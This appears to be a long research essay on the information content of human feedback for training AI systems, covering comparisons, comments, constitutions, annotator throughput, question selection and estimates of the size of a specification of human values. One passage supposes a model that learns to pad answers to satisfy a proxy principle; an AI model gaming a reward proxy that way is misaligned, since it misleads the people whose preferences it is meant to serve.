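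Annotators also took almost three times as long to write a comment (182.5 seconds on average) as to make a comparison (61.5 seconds). Both averages exclude times under 20 seconds, which probably removed more comparisons than comments, so the true ratio may be higher.

The study measured the quality of summaries and did not test how well a learner could predict people's choices from comments, so it does not directly show how many comparisons a comment is worth. It does provide a baseline for such a test. Reward models correctly predicted 53% of new choices after training on 100 comparisons, 67% after 1,000 and 73% after 5,000. If a learner could reach 67% from 100 comments, each comment would be worth ten comparisons.

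### How little a single score conveys

Much of the newer work on text feedback comes from a different kind of training, in which a language model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer. The model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one score, often just right or wrong. These scores carry information about an answer key rather than anyone's values, but a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, and so does a person's thumbs up or down at the end of a long task.

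*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a training run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the model could absorb at most about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million attempts, so it could absorb at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines found that it could confine the changes from such training to a small add-on to the model, with about three million adjustable numbers, without losing performance, which is consistent with the training supplying little information.

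A pass/fail score carries one bit per attempt only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries 0.08 bits. The usual algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same score. With 16 attempts at a 1% success rate, that happens 85% of the time.

A model can learn far more from ordinary text than from a score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information in written text at about three bits per token, in line with Shannon's estimate. A 10,000-token attempt would therefore provide about 30,000 bits if the model learned from it as text, compared with at most one bit from its score.

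Yet models trained on scores often improve a great deal within ten training steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay. Training a model to imitate the text of its own successful attempts supplies many more bits but works less well. The essay's explanation is that the score's one bit is about success at the task, while most of the bits in text are about incidental details, such as which word came next in the middle of a solution.

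A long comment can likewise contain hundreds of bits and still give a learner less information about what the person wants than one click does. However, the essay assumes that the score measures exactly what the developer cares about, and human judgments fall well short of that. By the essay's own account, so few bits are enough only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour.

### Comments against scores

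Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether comments work better than scores. A small language model attempted a task, a much larger one wrote a critique, and the small model tried again. They aimed to improve the small model's first attempts, because users want a good answer without having to give feedback first.

Including the critiques in the conversation achieved little. On the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves, training over both attempts with the critique in view gave 35.2% accuracy on first attempts, compared with 37.3% for training on scores alone. This training did not carry the information in the critiques over to the first attempt. The researchers therefore tried two other methods. In "self-distillation", they trained the model to produce its improved second answers directly from the original question.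 In "feedback modelling", they trained it to predict the critiques.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

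Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then worked considerably worse on both tasks they tested, so the detail in the critiques accounted for much of the benefit.

But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. On the puzzles, the critiques probably conveyed much of the larger model's skill, which people's comments on their own preferences would not contain. Story writing is more a matter of taste, though AI judges supplied both the comments and the grades.

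*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback more directly. After a failed attempt, the method recalculates the probability of each token in the attempt, this time with the feedback given to the model. Tokens that become less probable are probably part of the mistake, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. In one example, the task was to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The recalculation identified the part of the code that included n. The feedback carries a lot of information for its length, because it overrides the usual reading of the request and the learner could hardly have predicted it.

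In the main programming test, the feedback consisted of error messages and failed test cases. The method solved 48.8% of problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong method that used only scores, and it reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts. Some of the gain comes from the method rather than the written feedback. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, Hübotter and colleagues used the model's own successful attempts in place of comments and still got 70.2%, against 66.6% for the comparison method.

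The two studies show that a learner can get much more information from text than from a score. Neither measures how much more a person's comment conveys about that person's values than a score does, because the main feedback in both came from a machine.

### Rules that people write once

Developers also write general principles in advance, in a document called a constitution or model specification that describes how they want their models to behave. This is language feedback that people give once and the developer applies to every case. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on criticisms that a language model had written by following such principles. Scheurer and colleagues note that this removed the cost of collecting comments from people.

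The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has more than 20,000 words. At 4.5 letters per word and Shannon's bounds of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, 20,000 words contain between 54,000 and 117,000 bits. Matching that would take roughly 150,000 to 325,000 comparisons at 0.36 bits each. The amount of value information must be much smaller, because the document includes explanations and repetition, and much of it describes conduct that a model trained on human writing would already expect people to want.

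As with model-written rubrics, applying a principle to a million conversations makes it useful in more cases but adds no human value information. Writing the principle takes the same effort however often it is applied, so a developer can justify spending months on a single page. That page mainly describes the values of the people who wrote and approved it, who may be few compared with the annotators who produced a set of comparisons.

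### How written rules go wrong

A mistaken comparison is one data point among thousands, and the others can outvote it. A mistaken rule affects every case it covers.

People often state rules more broadly than they mean them. The person who wrote the rule about doses was probably thinking of patients asking for advice, but the rule as written also covers a nurse checking the maximum dose in a reference table. If the rule matches the person's wishes for 95% of the 30 medicines, with unpredictable exceptions, it removes about 21 bits of uncertainty instead of 30, which is still a lot for one sentence. But a learner that treats the rule as exact will be confidently wrong about one or two medicines and will have no reason to ask about them. Adding a reason, such as "because children need smaller doses", can help because it suggests that the nurse's question is an exception and that the patient's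 weight may matter too.

Vague instructions can be read in several ways. "Keep it brief" might mean 50 words to one person and 150 to another. If a learner considers both readings equally likely, it knows what to do wherever they agree and needs one more bit to settle all the other cases. A single error-free comparison between a 50-word answer and a 150-word answer could supply that bit. Comments and comparisons work well together because a comment narrows the possibilities to a few, and a well-chosen comparison picks out one of them.

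Rules can also conflict. "Never give a dose without asking the patient's age" clashes with "answer urgent questions immediately" when someone asks about a dose during an asthma attack. If the writer didn't foresee this case, neither rule shows which should take priority. Ten rules can be ranked in 10! ways, so an unranked list leaves up to 21.8 bits unstated. Even a complete ranking may be too crude if a serious breach of a minor rule should outweigh a trivial breach of a major one.

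Finally, people's stated principles may differ from their choices. The summary experiment offers some indirect evidence. For each post, the same annotator wrote both the comment and an ideal summary, but the ideal summaries addressed the comment's main point only 74% of the time. It seems that people often leave out of their own writing what they have called the most important omission in someone else's, although the annotators had only 48 tokens, and the evaluators who checked for the point may have misjudged some cases.

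When a person's stated principles conflict with their choices, the data alone don't show which to trust. For example, someone may say they want frank criticism and then choose the more flattering of two reviews. The choice may show what they really like, or it may be a weakness that the stated principle is meant to correct. Counting bits doesn't resolve the conflict, because both responses carry information, possibly about different things the person values.

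### Working back from choices to principles

Developers can look for such mismatches by inferring principles from people's choices and showing them those principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) has a language model propose principles that might explain a set of pairwise choices, then merges similar proposals, tests how well each one reproduces the choices, and keeps the best. *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, described in the previous section, works similarly.

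A principle's usefulness as a summary depends on its length and accuracy. "Prefer the shorter answer" has 25 characters, or about 25 bits. If it predicts 65% of choices, and both sides are otherwise equally popular, it saves 1 − H(0.65) = 0.07 bits per choice. It therefore takes about 380 choices to save the 25 bits needed to state it. A principle of the same length that predicts 73% of choices would take about 160.

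Inconsistency among annotators limits how accurately any list of principles can predict their choices, just as it limits a reward model's measured accuracy. A list that predicts 70% of choices may capture nearly everything they have in common, or it may miss a lot. A reward model trained on the same data is a useful benchmark. In the summary experiment, the 13-billion-parameter reward model matched 73.4% of new choices. A one-page list that came close to that figure would predict choices almost as well, in a form people can read and dispute.

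A principle can match people's choices by luck. If a model proposes 1,000 principles unrelated to the choices, and researchers test them all on the same 100 comparisons, the best can be expected to match about 66 of the choices. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on choices they did not use to select the principle. Even then, a principle may predict choices without being the reason for them. Longer answers tend to include more detail, so "prefer the longer answer" might accurately predict the choices of people who care only about detail. A model that followed this principle would learn to pad its answers, and those same people would object to the padding.

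## Information per minute of human time

An annotator can spend an hour on hundreds of clicks or on a few careful comments. We can compare the two by their throughput, the value information delivered per unit of time. Kluver and colleagues calculated throughput for film ratings by multiplying bits per rating by ratings per second. They combined results from two earlier experiments and estimated 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale.

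Dividing bits per rating by bits per minute gives 3.9 seconds for a film rating on a two-point scale and 4.3 seconds for one on a ten-point scale. The ten-point rating carries nearly twice as much information and takes less than half a second longer. These times exclude watching the film. If someone had to watch a two-hour film for each rating, the ten-point scale would yield about 0.4 bits an hour instead of 11 bits a minute.

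### Reading, deciding and answering

The time a query takes has three parts, so

bits per minute = I / (reading time + deciding time + answering time),

where I is the value information in the answer. Reading here includes watching a video, running a program or checking a source.

Giving the answer is often the smallest part of the time a judgment takes, even when the answer is a written comment. In the summary experiment in the previous section, annotators took 182.5 seconds on average to produce a comment of roughly 80 characters. The 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024). At that speed and five characters a word, typing the comment takes about 19 seconds. Annotators spent the other 160 seconds or so reading and working out what to say, so dictation would save at most about a tenth of the time.

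Long reading times favour feedback that conveys more per item. Take two kinds of feedback on the same item, carrying I₁ and I₂ bits and needing d₁ and d₂ seconds for deciding and answering. If the second carries more bits but takes longer, it has the higher throughput once the reading time exceeds

(I₁d₂ − I₂d₁) / (I₂ − I₁).

For example, suppose one overall rating carries 0.44 bits and takes 4.3 seconds after reading, while five attribute scores together carry 1 bit and take 21.5 seconds. The five scores give more bits per minute if reading the text takes more than about 9 seconds, which is about 37 words at 240 words a minute.

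The same reasoning applies to the halo effect, which annotators can reduce by scoring each attribute in a separate task. In the earlier example, two scores carried 1.66 bits when given together and 2.32 bits without the halo. For a text that takes 50 seconds to read, scoring both attributes at once yields 1.70 bits a minute and scoring them separately yields 1.28. Separate tasks yield more bits a minute only for texts that take less than about 6 seconds to read.

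### What each kind of feedback yields

The next table estimates throughput for chatbot answers of 200 words. It rests on these assumptions:

- Annotators read 240 words a minute, so each answer takes 50 seconds. The user's question takes no time.
- An annotator's overall impression of an answer has a reliability of 0.5, close to the agreement that HelpSteer2's annotators reached before the researchers filtered their scores. Ratings, comparisons and rankings all report the same kind of impression.
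- Each score takes 4.3 seconds after reading, as for films.
- Choosing between two answers takes 5.3 seconds after reading, and ranking four takes 17.3. These times come from Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, who timed online workers judging single words. Decisions about whole answers probably take longer.
- A comment takes 182.5 seconds including reading, as in the summary experiment.

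All the bit values are estimates from earlier sections or from the same normal model. The last column shows what the values would be if reading took no time.

| Feedback | Bits per query | Minutes per query | Bits per minute | Bits per minute without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on five points | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 6.1 |
| Comparison of two answers | 0.28 | 1.8 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Ranking of four answers | 1.05 | 3.6 | 0.29 | 3.6 |
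| Five attribute scores | about 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| Comment conveying only the kind of flaw | at most 1.04 | 3.0 | at most 0.34 | – |
| Comment stating a rule worth 4 bits | 4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | – |
| Comment stating a rule worth 30 bits | 30 | 3.0 | 9.9 | – |

Among the clicks, the five attribute scores give the least information per minute when there is nothing to read, but the most when there is. Comments vary most because the information they add depends on what the learner already assumed. In the summary experiment, a comment took about three times as long as a comparison, so it had to carry about three times as much value information, or 0.92 bits, to match the comparison's information per minute.

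Comparisons yield less information per minute than ratings because the annotator has to read two answers to give at most one bit. Part of this gap may matter less because two ratings also give information about how good both answers are overall, which a developer may not need when choosing between answers to the same question. Two ratings carry roughly 0.44 bits about the difference alone, compared with 0.28 for a comparison, which takes almost as long.

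The bigger uncertainty is whether people form equally reliable impressions when they rate answers separately and when they compare them side by side. Two annotators with a reliability of 0.5 make the same choice 67% of the time. If side-by-side comparison raised that to about 75%, comparisons would match pairs of ratings. The translation study discussed earlier found no such advantage before filtering, but people may need to see answers side by side to notice a small difference in tone or detail.

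Judging several outputs after a single reading also increases the information per minute. Someone who has spent ten minutes reading a report can rank four short summaries of it in less than another minute, which yields more than twice as many bits per minute as rating a single summary. Under the table's assumptions, rating all four would yield even more.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

To compare such different answers, a learner needs a common way to interpret them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done. A grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, whose reward the learner can evaluate.

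| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two behaviours | The chosen behaviour |
| Demonstration | Any behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour shown |
| Physical correction | Any push on the robot | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping at that moment, or carrying on |
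| Instruction in words | Anything the person could have said | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |

The probability that a person chooses option c is then

P(c) = exp[β r(ψ(c))] / Σ exp[β r(ψ(c′))],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

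The learner combines these probabilities with its prior to work out which rewards are likely. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes reward model training in the same way, and points out that developers have to assume the rule that links a person's values to their feedback.

Feedback with a large choice set can be very informative. A demonstration has an enormous choice set. In Jeon and colleagues' example of a robot crossing a room, a demonstration rules out more possible rewards than a comparison does. Both paths in the comparison reach the goal, so the choice between them shows only whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug. The demonstration also shows that the goal matters, since the person could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else.

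Some choices take no extra time. If a person lines up their shoes by the door, a robot can infer without asking that they care about the shoes. Doing nothing can also be informative. If a supervisor would switch a robot off in 1% of situations, each decision to press the button or leave it alone carries at most 0.08 bits, but nearly all of these decisions need no action, though the supervisor has to be watching.

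The weakness is that the learner usually has to guess the choice set. Suppose an annotator can only delete sentences from an answer, but the learner assumes the annotator could also have rewritten the answer. The learner will infer that the annotator liked every sentence that remained, when the annotator may have had no way to fix some of them.

### Experiments across feedback types

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that calculates the expected information from several types of question and selects the best one. Callaghan (2024), one of the developers, lists demonstrations, corrections, preferences and yes-or-no critiques among the types. A developer can also assign a cost to each type. The algorithm switches between question types as it learns, and it performed more consistently across tasks than earlier methods.

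Switching the type of judgment requested can yield more information per minute. Suppose a demonstration supplies 3 bits in two minutes and a comparison supplies 0.5 bits in ten seconds. Comparisons then yield 3 bits a minute, twice the 1.5 from demonstrations. Once the learner can predict most comparisons, each might supply only 0.1 bits, so they yield 0.6 bits a minute and demonstrations become the better request.

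Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of features, and comparisons of features. They used ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and traffic. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons. But each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback, and a demonstration of fifty steps counted as one piece, the same as a single choice. The results are therefore little help in deciding how best to use a person's time.

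Added noise reduced accuracy more for reward models trained on ratings and comparisons than for those trained on descriptions. Combining all six types of feedback matched the best single type for one robot but did no better than the average type for another.

Metz and colleagues also found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the trained robot performed. In one environment, a humanoid robot came close to expert performance even though its learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. More bits about the reward don't guarantee better behaviour, because training may depend on only some of them.

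Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured human time in a task where a model learned which words people consider positive and which negative. For each query, an annotator would label one word, pick and label the most positive or most negative of four, or rank all four and mark where the positive words end. The timings came from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. The training data came from simulated annotators, whose answers followed the spread of real people's scores.

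| Question | Most it can carry (bits) | Seconds per question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick and label one of four | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

The last column is the product of the previous two. The paper lists about 4.3 bits for the ranking, but its formula, log₂ 5!, gives 6.9. Picking cut the number of questions by a factor of 2.8 and ranking by a factor of 6.9, almost exactly in line with the maximum number of bits each answer can carry. Measured in minutes, ranking lost most of this advantage and came out slightly behind picking.

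The best question size also depended on how long people took to answer. Bits per second peaked at three words for picking but kept rising for ranking up to ten words, the largest set tested. Using the question type and size with the highest rate cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. With a different set of response times, picking from two words would have been best.

### Choosing questions by expected information

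A learner can also save time by choosing which items to ask about. Before asking, it can calculate the expected information from a question as

expected information = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction).

The averages run over the hypotheses the learner still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. This is the second form of mutual information from the first section, and it is higher for questions on which the hypotheses predict different answers with high confidence.

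Suppose a learner gives even odds to two hypotheses: that a person wants frank reviews of their writing, and that they want gentle ones. It can show them one of three pairs:

| Pair of reviews | Predicted choice of the first if the person wants frankness | Predicted choice of the first if the person wants gentleness | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and gentle | 90% | 10% | 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 |
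| Two nearly identical ones | 50% | 50% | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Accurate and full of errors | 95% | 95% | 0.29 − 0.29 = 0 |

Only the first pair is worth asking about. Dividing expected information by expected time can change the ranking of pairs. If the frank and gentle reviews take ten minutes to read, it is better to ask about a pair of short extracts that carries 0.28 bits and takes one minute.

In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' simulations, choosing items this way reduced the number of labels needed for 75% accuracy from more than 2,000 to about 1,300, the number of picks from about 700 to 500, and the number of rankings from 315 to 196. These savings of roughly 30% to 40% come on top of the gain from using richer questions. On photographs, reaching 63% accuracy took 84% fewer questions with well-chosen rankings than with labels.

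The robot experiments by Wilde and colleagues show that choosing questions well can help a robot learn as much as allowing richer answers. In the simulated driving task, random questions with three possible answers gave a similarity of 0.64 between the learned and true weights. Replacing the three answers with a slider raised it to 0.75, while keeping them but choosing the questions well raised it to 0.77. When 18 people taught the drink-serving robot with a slider, well-chosen questions led to better predictions of their later answers than random questions did.

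Searching for the best question takes computing time, and the person may have to wait. Bıyık therefore also studies methods that choose a whole batch of questions at once.

### Why the best question may be impossible to judge

The second term of the formula is supposed to steer the learner away from questions that people answer at random. In the word task, it discouraged questions about neutral words such as "table", because the learner's model predicts noisy answers for words near the boundary between positive and negative. The model doesn't account for differences that are large but hard to see.

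Suppose the learner must infer whether a person cares more about accuracy or fluency. It selects a fluent answer with a subtle error and a plain answer without one for the person to compare. It predicts that someone who values accuracy will choose the plain answer 90% of the time, and someone who values fluency only 10% of the time. The pair appears to offer 0.53 bits, as much as the pair of frank and gentle reviews.

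If people notice the error only one time in ten and otherwise choose by fluency, those who value accuracy pick the plain answer just 18% of the time, and the choice carries about 0.01 bits. Worse, they pick the fluent answer the other 82% of the time, and the learner then becomes 90% confident that they value fluency.

Choosing informative questions can make this error more common than choosing random ones, because the learner's hypotheses' predictions differ most on pairs where one answer has an important but hidden flaw. If the learner accounted for how rarely people notice the flaw, it would skip these pairs and avoid the wrong conclusion, but it would then learn nothing about subtle flaws from human judgments. To teach it about them, developers have to give people more time or make the flaws easier to see.

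### Outputs that take hours to check

An AI agent may work for days on a program and leave hundreds of files to check. Suppose a reviewer needs two hours and reaches the right pass-or-fail verdict 75% of the time. The verdict then carries 0.19 bits, or 0.09 bits per hour.

Whether skimming yields more information per hour depends on how accurate a short look is. If a ten-minute look gave the right verdict 60% of the time, six of them would carry 0.17 bits in an hour, almost twice as much as without skimming. But if the flaws appear only after long testing, the accuracy after ten minutes might be 52%, and an hour of skimming would carry 0.007 bits. Xing's finding that information is proportional to the square of attention applies to this second case. As long as attention grows in proportion to the time spent, doubling the time per item quadruples the bits per item and doubles the bits per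 hour.

When a reviewer spends an hour reading each item, a single click leaves out most of what they learned. By the table's estimates, a rating yields 0.44 bits an hour, and a comparison yields only 0.14 because it takes two hours of reading. Five attribute scores yield about 1 bit an hour. A 4-bit comment yields nearly 4 bits an hour, since writing it adds only a few minutes.

Asking about only parts of the work can save even more time. A run of 200 steps may contain only two whose acceptability the learner can't predict, such as deleting an old backup and emailing a client. If each question takes a minute and supplies 0.53 bits, the rate is over 300 times that of the two-hour verdict. But the reviewer then sees only the steps the learner already considers doubtful, so a serious mistake in a step it thinks harmless goes unchecked. Some of the reviewer's time should therefore go to steps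 picked at random.

More time doesn't always improve a judgment much. A reviewer can read a research proposal in half an hour, but its value may depend on results that nobody will have for years, so another hour with the text might help only slightly. Two experts who want the same thing from the research may still disagree because they expect different results. Asking them for their predictions separately from their priorities would show which part of the disagreement concerns values.

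### Help from an AI critic

An AI model can read the work first and point out possible flaws. This can shorten the reading and help people notice more flaws, but the model may also report some that don't exist.

Suppose half the programs in a set have a serious flaw. Without help, reviewers report a flaw in 40% of the flawed programs and 10% of the good ones. The table shows how much information a verdict would carry if a critic helped reviewers catch 70% of the flawed programs but also caused more false alarms.

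| Review | Flaws found | False alarms | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Careful critic | 70% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Careless critic | 70% | 40% | 0.07 |

The careful critic doubles the information in each judgment even though it also doubles the false alarms, while the careless critic finds just as many real flaws but leaves the reviewer's judgments less informative than they were without help. In this example, a critic stops helping when false alarms reach about 35%. A critic that also halved the reading time would double the bits per minute at any given accuracy, so even one that slightly reduced the information per judgment could raise the bits per minute.

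However, some of these extra bits come from the critic. If reviewers always accept its report, their verdicts add no information to it. Developers could test for this by adding false criticisms to the report and checking whether reviewers reject them.

A critic's help is least problematic when it concerns facts. A critic can show that an answer gives the wrong dose, and the person judging the answer can then decide how much that matters. If the critic also says that the answer is too blunt, the person's agreement may reflect the critic's taste as much as the person's own.

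### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that human behaviour as a whole has a throughput of about 10 bits per second, which may limit how much more people could convey if the questions were better. They count how many distinct actions a person can choose among in a given time, leaving out variations that don't matter to the task. For instance, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. At about one bit per character, that is 10 bits a second.

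| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

Several of these figures come from champions. At the average typing speed of 51 words a minute, the same calculation gives 4 bits a second.

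The figures for reading and speech are well above 10 bits a second, so the limit is only rough. The figures also depend on what is being counted. The one for speech measures sounds. For the words in speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of only about 13 bits a second, and Zheng and Meister also get 13 for listening to English.

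The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the figure would be much higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Zheng and Meister had considered a different kind of unconscious processing, in which the brain slowly adapts to what it sees. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes learned only about 2 bits from the narrower range of angles. That doesn't answer the point about balance and walking, but Sauerbrei accepts their argument for conscious tasks, which include judging a chatbot's answers.

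At 10 bits a second, a person could convey 600 bits a minute, but the comparisons in the table above convey 0.16 bits a minute. Even the summary comments, with 50 to 100 bits of text in three minutes, used only about 3% to 5% of the limit. Annotators spend most of their time taking in information, much of it about the answer they are judging.

The limit covers only distinctions that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of a typist who presses a key slightly harder. The extra force doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. An annotator's response time wouldn't count either, although it can carry value information.

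## How many bits a specification of human values would take

Comparing chatbot answers provides 0.16 bits of information a minute, so it looks like a very slow way to teach a machine what people want. Whether it is too slow depends on how much the machine still has to learn. Estimates of that amount range from a few bits to several trillion, mainly because they assume different learners.

### What the learner still needs

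The description length of something is the length of the shortest message that would let a given receiver reconstruct it. When the message is a computer program and the receiver starts with no knowledge of the subject, mathematicians call this length Kolmogorov complexity. If the receiver already assigns probabilities to the possibilities, identifying one with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

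Suppose a learner must identify the right set of values among M = 1,048,576 possibilities. If it considers them all equally likely, it needs log₂ M = 20 bits. If it already gives the right set a probability of 1 in 8, it needs only 3 bits, even though the list is just as long. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 0.36 bits per comparison and assumes well-chosen questions.

| Probability the learner already gives the right set | Bits needed | Comparisons, if people make no errors | Comparisons at 0.36 bits each |
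|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2⁴⁰ (it expects something else) | 40 | 40 | about 112 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (all equally likely) | 20 | 20 | about 56 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 10 | about 28 |
| 1 in 8 | 3 | 3 | about 9 |

The first row shows that a learner with the wrong expectations needs more information than one with none.

The learner also needs fewer bits if it doesn't have to find exactly the right set. If 1,024 of the equally likely sets would lead to acceptable behaviour, finding any one of them takes 10 bits instead of 20.

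Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, combine prior knowledge and tolerance for error in one quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use a trained model θ.

Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program that reaches a given test score, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. For human values, though, nobody has a test that could supply the score.

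### Complex and fragile values

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values take a long description to specify, and that an AI given most of that description could still create a worthless future. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with almost every human value but no sense of boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. Another mind lacks only the value people place on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no conscious being enjoys them.

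Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, divides this view into three claims:

1. Values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena, for example, listed dozens of things that people value for their own sake, including health, truth, friendship and adventure.
2. Attempts to reduce them to one principle, such as pleasure, will fail.
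3. Losing a small part can destroy most of the worth. If 1,000 bytes specify worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%.

Arbital supports the second claim with a counting argument. Most 1,000-byte strings have no shorter description, because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. Arbital says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 could be compressed to 990 bytes, but that is roughly the fraction that could be shortened by ten bits. The fraction that could be shortened by ten bytes is below 1 in 10²³. The argument also assumes that values resemble a randomly chosen string. English text does not, since Shannon estimated that it carries about one bit of information per letter.

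Values may have a structure of their own that makes them shorter to describe. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, rejects the claim that they are irreducibly complex, because people can infer many of each other's values from a few. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if you have never seen that person near a scorpion. The total value of an outcome o is

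V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, and each impact is the change o makes to the chance of another outcome, multiplied by how much that outcome matters. Suppose someone rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccination would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 6 to them, and a learner that knows the other numbers needs no further bits to work this out.

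A thousand wants might follow from a handful of basic values. But the learner also has to know what the person believes, since someone who thinks a vaccine causes flu will want to avoid it. De Font-Reaulx doesn't estimate the number of basic values, which is what's in dispute. Arbital accepts that people often pursue freedom because it makes them happier, but argues that they would still want freedom if an AI could make them happy without it.

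How well a specification of human values tolerates errors is a separate question from how long it is. Yudkowsky compares such a specification to a phone number: getting 90% of the digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that values work this way. In medicine, according to the post, a few mistakes kill quickly, such as treating colds with large doses of strychnine, but most do much less harm. It would be a strange coincidence if every part of human values were equally essential. Another reason given is that most children turn out fine even though their parents fall well short of perfection.

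Parents can hear their children complain, though, and can't remake the world. The minds in Yudkowsky's examples pursue a fixed goal without limit, and nobody can correct them. Arbital restricts its claim about complexity to an AI that learns nothing more from people after it is finished. An AI that keeps asking could in principle recover the missing 50 bytes, or 400 bits, from about 1,100 comparisons at 0.36 bits each. But the comparisons would have to cover the right subject, and Arbital warns that the data may contain no case where the missing part makes a difference. For example, few annotators would think to ask whether anyone in a happy future has to be conscious.

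The LessWrong post puts the length of a usable description at between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes, or 0.8 billion to 8 trillion bits. Even the shortest description in that range would be thousands of times longer than Anthropic's constitution. The lower figure is based partly on a guess at how much a good zookeeper reads, about ten long volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine. The higher figure allows for a hundred volumes on each of a hundred subjects, from sociology to ecology. Most of this is knowledge of how to look after people, which a learner can get from existing books. The post assumes a language model is already available, and a commenter adds that the description is much shorter for a learner that already has a snapshot of the internet.

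### What the genome can hold

The genome gives another way to limit the length of the description. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so its storage capacity is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. But Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* argues that what people intuitively mean by the information in a genome requires a different definition of a bit, and that nobody yet knows enough to measure it.

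The useful part of the genome may be much smaller. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* recounts a limit that Yudkowsky derived from the rate of copying errors. In mammals, each DNA letter has about a 10⁻⁸ chance of changing per generation. If 10⁸ letters mattered, each offspring would have about one new error among them. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can't remove errors much faster than that, so mammals can maintain at most about 10⁸ meaningful letters, or 200 million bits (25 megabytes). Those bits have to specify the whole body, so only some of them can concern values.

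Genes may also be unable to specify most values directly. A LessWrong post, *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, notes that people learn concepts such as death, and that nobody can predict where in the brain a learned concept will form. Congenitally blind people, for instance, develop very different functional areas from sighted people. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the eyes, because the eyes' connections are predictable, but they probably couldn't wire up a detector for thoughts about death. The post concludes that genes supply fairly simple machinery and that people learn the rest.

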